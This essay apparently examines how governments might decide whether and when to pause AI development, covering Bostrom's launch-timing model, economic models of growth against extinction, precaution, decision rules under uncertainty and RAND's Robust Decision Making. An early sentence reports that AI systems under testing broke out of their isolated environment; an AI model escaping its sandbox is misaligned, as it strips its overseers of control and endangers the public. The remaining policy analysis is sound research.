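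Safety research may also speed up after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before its developers release it. Bostrom expects rapid progress in this period because researchers could examine the actual system and use it to help them. After weeks or months they would have solved the easiest problems, and progress would slow down. Under these assumptions, the best pause comes just after the system is ready and usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, the best choice is to speed up earlier work to reach this productive period sooner.

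This conclusion depends on the catastrophe happening only at launch. But the OpenAI systems that broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026 were still being tested. If an unreleased system can do serious harm, pausing after it is built is riskier than the model implies, which strengthens the case for pausing before it is built.

Safety tests let developers decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average estimate of the risk is 50 percent before any test. Passing a test at the start would lower it to about 20 percent, and failing would raise it to about 80 percent. The best rule is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. However,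 the tests are bad at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

### Who would want an earlier launch

How long a person should want to wait depends on their chance of dying. Given the table's starting risk and safety progress, someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, because for them any risk below 44 percent is worth taking at once. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait 4.8 years, until the risk falls to 6 percent.

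Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. The first group has less to lose, and the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He adds that people's actual preferences may differ, for example because grandparents care about their grandchildren's chances, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out because younger people also have parents they want to save.

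Giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, as a prioritarian would, makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average, and so more time to wait, even though populations in poor countries are younger.

Some people think that a life of about seventy years is complete and that further years add little. By that measure, the old are well off because they have already had nearly everything, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, which is a reason to launch later. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that people who find it plausible are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which he expects superintelligence to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange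 for excellent health.

The argument about poor people also assumes that new treatments would reach them quickly. It leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries, which matters a great deal here. A poor person who expected to get the treatments twenty years after everyone else would face the full risk of a launch and have much less reason to hurry.

### People who do not exist yet

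Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are already alive. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also counted everyone who might live in the future and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around us loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. This seems to be a reason to move quickly, but extinction would lose all future lives. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

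The 2003 paper noted that someone who cares mainly about people living now should put more weight on speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out this case in detail and leaves for later work the case where future people count equally.

The answer depends directly on whether individual deaths count or only human extinction. A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, weighs the risk that launching a superintelligence destroys humanity against the risk that something else does so first. The launch rule has the same form as before, but *m* is now the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which is far smaller than a person's chance of dying. If *m* is 0.1 percent, with *s* = 0.25 and a starting risk of 20 percent as before, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.4 percent, after almost 16 years instead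 of three. A government that feared a devastating war and put *m* at 1 percent would launch after less than seven years, at a risk of 3.8 percent.

Even modest concern for later generations can justify a longer delay. In the simplified example, launching after 3.2 years gives a person alive today the best chance of a very long life, 84 percent. Giving up a tenth of that chance would allow a wait of about ten and a half years and cut the risk of extinction at launch from 9 percent to 1.4 percent. Delaying past the best date for present people lowers their chances only slightly at first, while the risk to everyone who might live later keeps falling.

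When critics brought up future generations, Bostrom replied that he would defend a concern for existing people alone only as part of a more complete view. He also pointed out, correctly, that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people centuries away. But most voters would probably still object to a policy that made everyone alive better off and later ended the human race.

### Economic growth against extinction

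In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for higher living standards. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). Each additional year of using the AI brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 1 percent of the value of life, so using it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

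"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. How long people should use it depends on how quickly extra money stops making them better off. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, the model has people use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. If wellbeing instead has an upper limit, which many economists find more realistic, people in the model's standard case should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual chance of extinction is 2 percent, they should never start using the AI in either case.

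Jones then considers a one-time gamble and allows that AI might also reduce mortality. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for growth of 10 percent a year.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost the same gain from each doubling) | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
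| Very quickly (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The right-hand column is higher because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra money does. In the middle row, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, but halving the death rate raises it to 29 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a risk that builds up gradually and likewise finds that people with a risk aversion above one should tolerate very little of it, however much AI speeds up growth. So the case for accepting a high risk depends far more on medicine than on wealth.

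Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting, which affects his results for people who care about the distant future. If they give future generations almost as much weight as present ones, and AI halves the death rate, the risk they would accept rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. In his model, refusing the gamble means giving up those longer lives forever. If people could take the gamble later at better odds, concern for future generations would be a reason to wait, as it is in *Astronomical Waste*.

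Houlden added the option of pausing to this model in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*. The original code had an error that made it miss some of the best answers. The version corrected in August 2025 finds that some pause is best for certain settings. Results from these models can be hard to check even though the models are simple.

### Adopting AI slowly in order to learn

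In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that already exists, so their results apply more to deployment limits than to a pause in training. In their model, nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous, and if a disaster shows that it is, some industries that have adopted it can't go back to the old technology. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in a few of the least dangerous industries and extend it to others as time passes without a disaster.

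In their example, the chance that the danger exists starts at 20 percent, and if it exists, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. That chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. A disaster would cause damage in each industry of between one and five times its output, and half of the industries couldn't switch back to the old technology. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 percent.

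Faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly, but only if the potential damage would exceed the benefits. First, assuming that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, faster growth makes a disaster worse. Second, if the economy will be much richer later, postponing some of the gains by a few years matters less. For industries with small potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

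Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the harm. A government can correct this by taxing use, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a better record.

Two assumptions make the plan especially slow. The first is that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge they might, wider early use would teach them more, although it could also add to the danger. The second is that the technology doesn't extend lives, so a delay only reduces output. Including the medical benefits Bostrom considers would make a 40-year wait look much worse.

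### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Almost every result so far depends on how quickly research reduces the danger (*s* in the simplified formula), which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing *s*. The scenario runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at almost everything, a period of 18 months at full speed. The regulator wants to limit the monthly chance of catastrophe without delaying development by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

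Without safety research, the danger at the end of development would be 57 times the limit, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the halvings would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed here, the regulator can't keep both promises under any plan.

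Gan's preferred plan is to do safety research first and then develop AI along the original path, starting later. By then the laboratory has more computing power, so it can follow that path with a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just strong enough for the plan to keep both promises, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the five-year loss can be as little as 4.1 percent.

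These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 5 percent would see much less reason to make customers wait. More generally, better evidence about safety research reduces the burden of a delay, because a regulator who knows that the research works well can require a shorter one.

### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to settling the question by calculation. He points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, although everyone on Earth would share the risk. He thinks that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe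 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that most would reject the question and refuse even a 1 percent chance.

The comparison with surgery partly answers the objection that launching advanced AI endangers people who haven't agreed to it. A delay also endangers people without their consent, including patients who will die before a cure arrives. But a surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, while a failed launch would also kill people who wanted to wait.

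The models also count a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones observes that many people feel these are different, which could justify accepting less risk. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a tenth of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This defence is weaker for the company or government that decides to launch, since it would be creating the danger itself.

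Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to change the timing have other effects, such as a pause backfiring. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him avoid responsibility for conclusions others will draw. Some readers did draw them, including Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, who summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it". He added that slowing down might make sense at the very end, which is close to Bostrom's practical advice for anyone who wants some, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

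## Which decision rule fits when nobody knows the odds?

The models of delay give a best launch date only if someone can estimate, in numbers, the danger and how fast research reduces it. A government without those numbers still has to decide, since doing nothing is also a choice. The rules that decision theorists have proposed for this situation often lead to different choices, and applying them all to one invented case is the easiest way to see why.

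### Three policies and three futures

Suppose a government can set no limit on AI development, order a pause, or adopt a conditional limit, which slows the most advanced work but lapses after some months if rival countries haven't matched it. The government doesn't know whether advanced AI is a serious risk, or whether rivals would stop if it stopped. The payoffs below measure every benefit and harm in one unit.

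| | Serious risk, rivals would also stop | Low risk | Serious risk, rivals would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −100 | 20 | −100 |
| Pause | −20 | 10 | −130 |
| Conditional limit | −45 | 17 | −105 |

Compared with no limit, the pause has a net effect of +80 in the first future, −10 in the second and −30 in the third, where the work moves to less careful developers abroad. So the pause could turn out better or worse than no limit.

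The columns describe what rivals *would* do if they faced a limit because, as Helgeson points out, standard decision models need futures that don't depend on the choice. If the first column read "rivals stop", ordering a pause might make that outcome more likely, and a single set of odds would no longer work for all three rows.

If one option did at least as well as the others in every column, the government could choose it without knowing any odds. Decision theorists call this dominance. It is the least controversial rule because it needs only a ranking of the options within each future. But most hard decisions have no dominant option, and neither does this table, where the pause is best in the first future and no limit is best in the other two.

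### Expected value

Suppose two advisers agree that the risk has a 60 percent chance of being low, but disagree about rivals. The first gives the three futures probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 percent, and the second gives them 20, 60 and 20 percent. For the first adviser, the pause has an expected value of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−130) = −35. The same calculation gives the other expected values.

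| | First adviser (10%, 60%, 30%) | Second adviser (20%, 60%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −28 | −28 |
| Pause | −35 | −24 |
| Conditional limit | −25.8 | −19.8 |

The pause is 7 units worse than no limit according to the first adviser and 4 units better according to the second. If those were the only two options, the government would have to decide which adviser understands foreign governments better. It doesn't have to, because the conditional limit is the best option by both advisers' estimates. If the chance of low risk stays at 60 percent, the conditional limit remains best as long as the chance of the first future is between about 6 and 28 percent.

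Expected value needs a probability for every future and a value for every outcome on a common scale. Its best-known weakness is that it can be calculated from any numbers, and the answer looks equally precise whether a 20 percent probability came from a thousand similar cases or from a guess made in a meeting.

The rule also leaves out the dislike of gambling that made Bostrom expect people to refuse his coin flip. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, but most people would gladly pay the $20, for the same reason they buy insurance.

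If we treat all the futures as equally likely, the result depends on how somebody divided up the possibilities. With three futures at odds of a third each, the pause beats no limit by about 13 units. If someone instead listed six different ways for AI to be low-risk, and gave all eight futures equal odds, the pause would be slightly worse than no limit. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, illustrates the problem with a book of unknown colour drawn from a shelf. The chance that the book is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if they are all the colours there are. Greaves thinks equal odds are still right in some cases, such as a coin toss about which one knows nothing else, but nobody has a natural list of the ways AI could turn out.

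### The worst case and the largest regret

Maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst outcomes are −100 for no limit, −130 for the pause and −105 for the conditional limit, so maximin chooses no limit. Worst-case thinking does not favor restrictions here because the worst future in this table is one in which restrictions backfire.

Maximin needs no probabilities or numerical scale, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. The drawback is that it ignores everything else in the table, so here a difference of 5 units in the third future outweighs one of 55 units in the first. If leaving AI unrestricted led to a loss of 110 units in the third future instead of 100, maximin would switch to the conditional limit.

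The result also depends on whether the government applies the rule to total outcomes or to net effects. Doing nothing always has a net effect of zero, so maximin applied to net effects rejects any measure that could make matters worse, no matter how unlikely the harm is or how much good the measure would probably do. Much casual opposition to AI restrictions seems to follow this reasoning.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable when we can't estimate them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are clear. A government that is pessimistic only because it doesn't know the odds should become less so as the evidence improves, while one that doesn't want to risk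 its citizens' lives has no such reason to change.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same future.

| Regret | Serious risk, rivals would also stop | Low risk | Serious risk, rivals would continue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
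| Pause | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Conditional limit | 25 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

The rule picks the conditional limit, which is never the best choice but is never far behind the best. It needs no probabilities either, but it does need all the outcomes on one scale because it subtracts one from another. It also needs a complete list of options, since its best-known flaw is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others the rule picks.

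For example, suppose somebody proposes a vast joint safety programme with rival countries, with payoffs of 20, −60 and −150. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But its high payoff in the first future raises every other option's regret there. The pause now has a largest regret of 40 and the conditional limit one of 65, so the rule switches from the conditional limit to the pause. Defenders of the regret rule can say that the new option adds real information about what was achievable. Still, an official who wanted a particular result could get it by adding hopeless proposals to the list.

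### What happens when one payoff changes

The conditional limit may be more dangerous than the table shows. When it lapses, companies that have fallen behind foreign rivals may race to catch up and skip safety work. If this lowers the limit's payoff in the third future from −105 to −140, its largest regret rises to 40. The pause then becomes the minimax-regret choice, because its largest regret is still 30.

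| Conditional limit's payoff if rivals continue | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value, first adviser | Expected value, second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −105 | No limit | Conditional limit | Conditional limit | Conditional limit |
| −140 | No limit | Pause | No limit | Pause |

Three of the four verdicts change, although the rules and the odds stay the same. Each verdict depends on both the rule and the payoffs, so two people who both minimise regret can disagree completely about a pause, and someone who uses maximin can agree with someone who calculates averages. Before arguing about which rule is right, it helps to check whether the two sides have filled in the table differently. In this case the difference depends on how companies would behave after a limit lapsed, which researchers could study.

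### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers rarely mention maximin or regret, but many have adopted the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The weak form in the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong form in the Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

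Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism, but a useful one when interested parties demand proof before accepting any regulation. Such demands have done real harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists among the motives for the principle the many early warnings that people disregarded, which led to significant damage that timely action could have avoided. But the weak form establishes only that doubt is a bad excuse for inaction. It doesn't determine which precaution to take or how much to give up for it, and it is compatible with all three policies in the table.

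The strong form of the precautionary principle, as Sunstein reads it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator demands long trials before approving a drug, some patients will die waiting for it, and if it doesn't, others may die from the drug. The nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan ran into the same problem. So do the options in the table. No limit might end in a loss of 100, the pause in a loss of 130 and the conditional limit in a loss of 105, so a rule against taking serious risks excludes all three.

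Sunstein also explains why the principle still seems to give clear answers. People usually apply it to the risks they happen to be looking at. They notice losses more than missed gains, easily recall dangers that have been in the news, and tend to overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who has just read about AI systems breaking into companies will see a pause as careful, while someone with a sick child may see it as reckless because it delays medical research.

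The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. He took three conditions for this from the political philosopher John Rawls: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that more and more people advocate a principle of this kind for possible catastrophes.

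Gardiner's version avoids the paralysis, but it doesn't help us choose between the options in the table. Maximin guarantees only −100 there, and nobody would be indifferent to the 80 units that a successful pause could add. Gardiner's version would give clear advice if one option were safe in every future and the others offered only a bit more wealth at the risk of disaster. People who favour a pause often think AI is such a case. Their opponents deny that the pause is safe, so the two sides disagree about the payoffs rather than the principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution, and that a collection of separate practices does better.

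Daniel Steel proposes building a different version of the precautionary principle for each situation. According to a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how much must be known about its cause, and what precaution follows. The precaution must be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, efficiency favours the one with the lowest cost.

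Suppose "serious harm" means making things, by some plausible mechanism, at least 20 units worse than they would have been without the measure. In the table, the pause could do 30 units of extra harm if rivals continue, so it fails the consistency test. The conditional limit could do only 5, so it passes. With the changed payoff, the conditional limit could do 40 and would also fail.

This seems the most useful form of the principle, because it makes a government apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of a measure as to the harms of AI. Its weak point is that Steel's conditions don't determine the threshold for "serious". If it were 35 units instead of 20, the pause would pass too.

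Whether any precise version of the precautionary principle can be coherent is still disputed. Martin Peterson has argued on mathematical grounds that any exact statement of the principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements on decisions, and Stewart (2025) takes up his argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Stewart counts maximin and minimax regret as expressions of the same cautious outlook. In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) found plenty of literature on when to take precautions but relatively little on how to share their costs fairly.

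### Ranges of probabilities

People who don't know the exact odds can sometimes still give a range. A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows that many people already think this way. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both choices, since the first makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if there are more. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

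Philosophers represent this state of mind with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the government's experts agree that the chance of low risk is 60 percent but will say only that the chance of the first future is between 10 and 20 percent. The two advisers' estimates are then the ends of that range. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares three rules for this situation.

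- The maximality rule allows any option unless some other single option has a higher expected value at every point in the range.
- The liberal rule allows an option only if it is the best somewhere in the range.
- The rule that theorists call Γ-maximin (with the Greek letter gamma) finds each option's lowest expected value anywhere in the range and picks the option for which this is highest.

In the original table, all three rules select the conditional limit, which beats both alternatives throughout the range. So not knowing the exact odds doesn't always matter. When the conditional limit's last payoff is −140, the pause beats it at every point in the range, so maximality and the liberal rule both exclude it. Both rules allow either the pause or no limit, since each of these options does better than the other in part of the range. Γ-maximin selects no limit, because its value is −28 everywhere,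 while the pause's value could be as low as −35.

Each rule has a known flaw. Maximality can allow options that aren't best under any odds. For example, if its last payoff were −133, the conditional limit would be worse than no limit in one part of the range and worse than the pause in the rest. Maximality would still allow it, because neither alternative would beat it throughout. The liberal rule forbids this option, but it also rules out the ordinary preferences in Ellsberg's urn. Γ-maximin treats the most pessimistic estimate of each option as if it were correct. Mogensen cites a proof that it can even require people to pay to avoid free information, which is awkward for a government that might want to keep its options open until it learns more.

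Maximality has another problem, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But maximality lets someone who can say only that the event's probability is between 10 and 90 percent refuse each bet in turn, and so miss the $5. A government could likewise reject one AI measure that helps only if rivals stop and another that helps only if they continue, because each looks too doubtful alone, even though the two together do well in either case. Judging measures as a package avoids this mistake, and is one of the ideas behind robust decision making, which looks for policies that do acceptably well across many futures.

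All three rules need somebody to set the range, and there is no accepted theory of how wide it should be. If the experts widened theirs to between 5 and 35 percent, having no limit would be best at one end, the pause at the other and the conditional limit in between, even in the original table. Maximality and the liberal rule would then allow all three policies. Widening the range can therefore leave the analysis with no advice to offer, even though it looks modest.

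### Cluelessness about the long run

The odds in the table cover a few years, but policies also have effects that last for centuries, and some philosophers think these make the problem far worse. Mogensen retells a story about a priest in Passau, Germany, who as a boy is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a good deed had terrible results that nobody could have foreseen. Smaller acts can also have distant effects, for instance by changing who meets whom and which children are born.

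Greaves thinks most such cases are harmless, and calls these simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the next century, but not helping her is just as likely to, because an exactly parallel story can be told about it. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in the expected value, though probably not in reality. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

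Greaves's main example is giving money for mosquito nets that prevent malaria. Saving children may make the population larger, or smaller if parents then have fewer babies, and either change could be good or bad. She says any large government policy has this structure, including going to war or raising taxes for schools. An AI pause has it too. A pause may improve humanity's long-run prospects by giving safety research more time, but it may also damage them by strengthening state surveillance or giving reckless developers a lead. The reasons on each side are so different in kind that nobody can treat them as symmetrical.

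*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even if Greaves is right, the complex cases are the ones that matter for policy.

If future people count as much as present people, as they do in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction would outweigh the lives that mosquito nets save directly. Nobody can say whether buying nets slightly raises or slightly lowers that risk. Mogensen concludes that, under the maximality rule, a donor who wants only to do the most good is not required to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants wishes to sick children. He suspects that the donor is not required to prefer projects meant to reduce the risk of extinction either, including work on AI, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aim.

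Whether cluelessness leaves every option permissible depends on the rule. Maximality can permit many options, since it excludes only those that a single alternative beats under every probability in the range. Greaves also considers a stricter rule, under which an act is permissible only if it is best under every probability in the range. When the probabilities disagree about which act is best, this rule permits nothing. Under a third version, it is indeterminate what the government may do. She finds this version the most promising way to explain why such choices are so uncomfortable. People mind picking at random when they can't tell which option is better, though not when they know the options are equally good.

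Two options can also both be permissible under maximality without being equal in value. If two policies were exactly tied, making one slightly better would decide the choice. But in the version with a payoff of −140, raising the value of setting no limit from −28 to −27 doesn't decide it, because the value of the pause still ranges from −35 to −24. So the choice can still matter when both options are permissible.

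### Ways out

The simplest rule is to settle on one set of odds and calculate the expected value. Greaves describes a sceptic who says that a rational person does this and has no reason to feel uneasy, and she admits that the sceptic may turn out to be right. A government that followed this rule would reach a decision, but the decision would rest on odds that an equally reasonable government could set differently.

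In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose that people set aside the effects they are clueless about. In bottom-up bracketing, they ignore everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, they look for the largest groups for which the comparison as a whole is determinate. With either method, effects on people alive now usually count for more in practice, because those are the ones we can estimate.

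The main objection to bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle, because each comparison leaves out different people. In this invented example, each group's payoff is known for two of the policies and uncertain for the third.

| | No limit | Pause | Conditional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 0 | Between −5 and 5 |
| Chip suppliers | Between −5 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Foreign users | 0 | Between −5 and 5 | 1 |

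No limit beats the pause because only the patients' preference is clear, and they do better without a limit. The pause beats the conditional limit because only the suppliers count in that comparison, and they do better with the pause. But the conditional limit beats no limit, because there only the foreign users count, and they do better with the conditional limit. The rankings therefore form a cycle. Kollin and colleagues reply that when people make a series of choices, a natural extension of their method stops anyone from exploiting this cycle to leave them worse off. That extension doesn't settle which of the three policies a government should choose.

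Bottom-up bracketing can also prefer an option that turns out worse overall in every possible future, which top-down bracketing never does. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up rule anyway, as a response centred on individual people. The essay came joint second in a 76-entry contest about cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. The judges, who included Mogensen and two of the inventors of bracketing, did not award a separate prize for an outstanding entry (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

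Another answer is to stop calculating long-run effects and rely on rules of thumb. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that people who are clueless about which act is right can still choose in a sensible way. People have tested rules such as "don't break promises" and "don't do anything you can't undo" many times, but only on effects they could observe. The forum comment *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why success on those effects should predict success over centuries. Nobody has a good reply, because nobody has watched a rule of thumb work for that long. This doubt barely weakens the case for rules that also bring benefits within a few years, such as giving a pause an expiry date, because a government can justify those by their near-term effects alone.

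## How can a policy be tested against many possible futures?

Three futures are too few to test a policy properly. Rivals might comply only partly, AI might become dangerous later than expected, or a limit could fail for a reason that none of the three futures includes. In the 1990s, researchers at RAND began using computers to compare policies across hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts using their method, Robust Decision Making, look for the conditions in which a policy fails, then for a policy that fails in fewer of them.

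In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, a chapter in the book by Marchau and colleagues, Lempert (2019) describes the method as a way of using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The chapter begins in 1982, when Argentina had occupied the Falkland Islands and a British fleet was two months away. RAND analysts who distrusted combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the war before it began. The colleagues declined because they thought the simulations gave insight, not predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the simulations could help the British choose which forces to send, which a model may do even if its forecasts are poor.

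### The five steps

1. The people involved frame the decision. They list the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that connect policies to results (usually a computer model), and the measures of success.
2. Analysts run each policy through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertainties, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
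3. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. They compare the trade-offs between the policies, for example between cost and reliability.
5. They revise the policies, add futures that might break the new versions, and repeat the process.

The third step is scenario discovery. An algorithm starts with all the runs and narrows the range of one uncertainty after another until most of the remaining runs are failures. The narrowed ranges describe the conditions in which the policy tends to fail. A good description is short, covers most of the failures and includes few successes. For example, a reservoir plan might fail if rainfall drops by a tenth and the population grows by a third.

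People can disagree throughout about how likely each future is, and the conditions under which a policy fails show them which disagreements matter. RAND analysts often prefer the policy that meets a set goal in the most futures, though they sometimes use minimax regret instead.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. In 1922, seven American states divided up 15 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres), and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. The river may not carry that much in the future. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river with the states, began a study in 2010 and hired RAND to find out whether Robust Decision Making would help. The Bureau then built the study's main analysis around the method.

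Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from historical records and others from climate models. The analysts simulated the river month by month from 2012 to 2060. One main test was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

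Existing management failed that test in many futures. Scenario discovery traced these failures to one main condition: the long-run average flow falls below 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought averages below 13 million. The historical record contained such conditions, so even someone who distrusted climate models had a reason to worry. The climate projections were all at least 2°F warmer, and in them the condition could occur even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past.

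The study then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the futures with declining supply, the two most reliable packages cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A third, which favoured the environment, protected Lake Mead less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The fourth contained only the measures common to the reliability and environmental packages, which limited both its cost and its effect.

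Afterwards, the states and the Bureau went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret, without having to agree on how dry the future would be. They might have chosen some of these measures anyway. The study also found many futures in which none of the packages was enough. The drought continued, and *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes its length and severity as unexpected.

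### Signposts and adaptive pathways

The Colorado packages were rules for when to act. Each year, a simulated manager checked three signposts: the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's average flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, called triggers, the manager started the next measure on a prepared list. The rules did reasonably well both in dry futures, where doing nothing worked badly, and in wet ones, where building everything at once wasted money. More sensitive triggers protected the lake in more futures but could cost more.

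Adaptive pathways extend this idea. Planners map which policies can follow one another, the conditions under which each stops being good enough, and the later choices each leaves open. Evan Bloom, a RAND researcher, drew up such a pathway for the Colorado River. If the river stayed about as dry as it had recently been, managers would add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 and then review the evidence. If the evidence pointed to a severe decline, they would raise the total to more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

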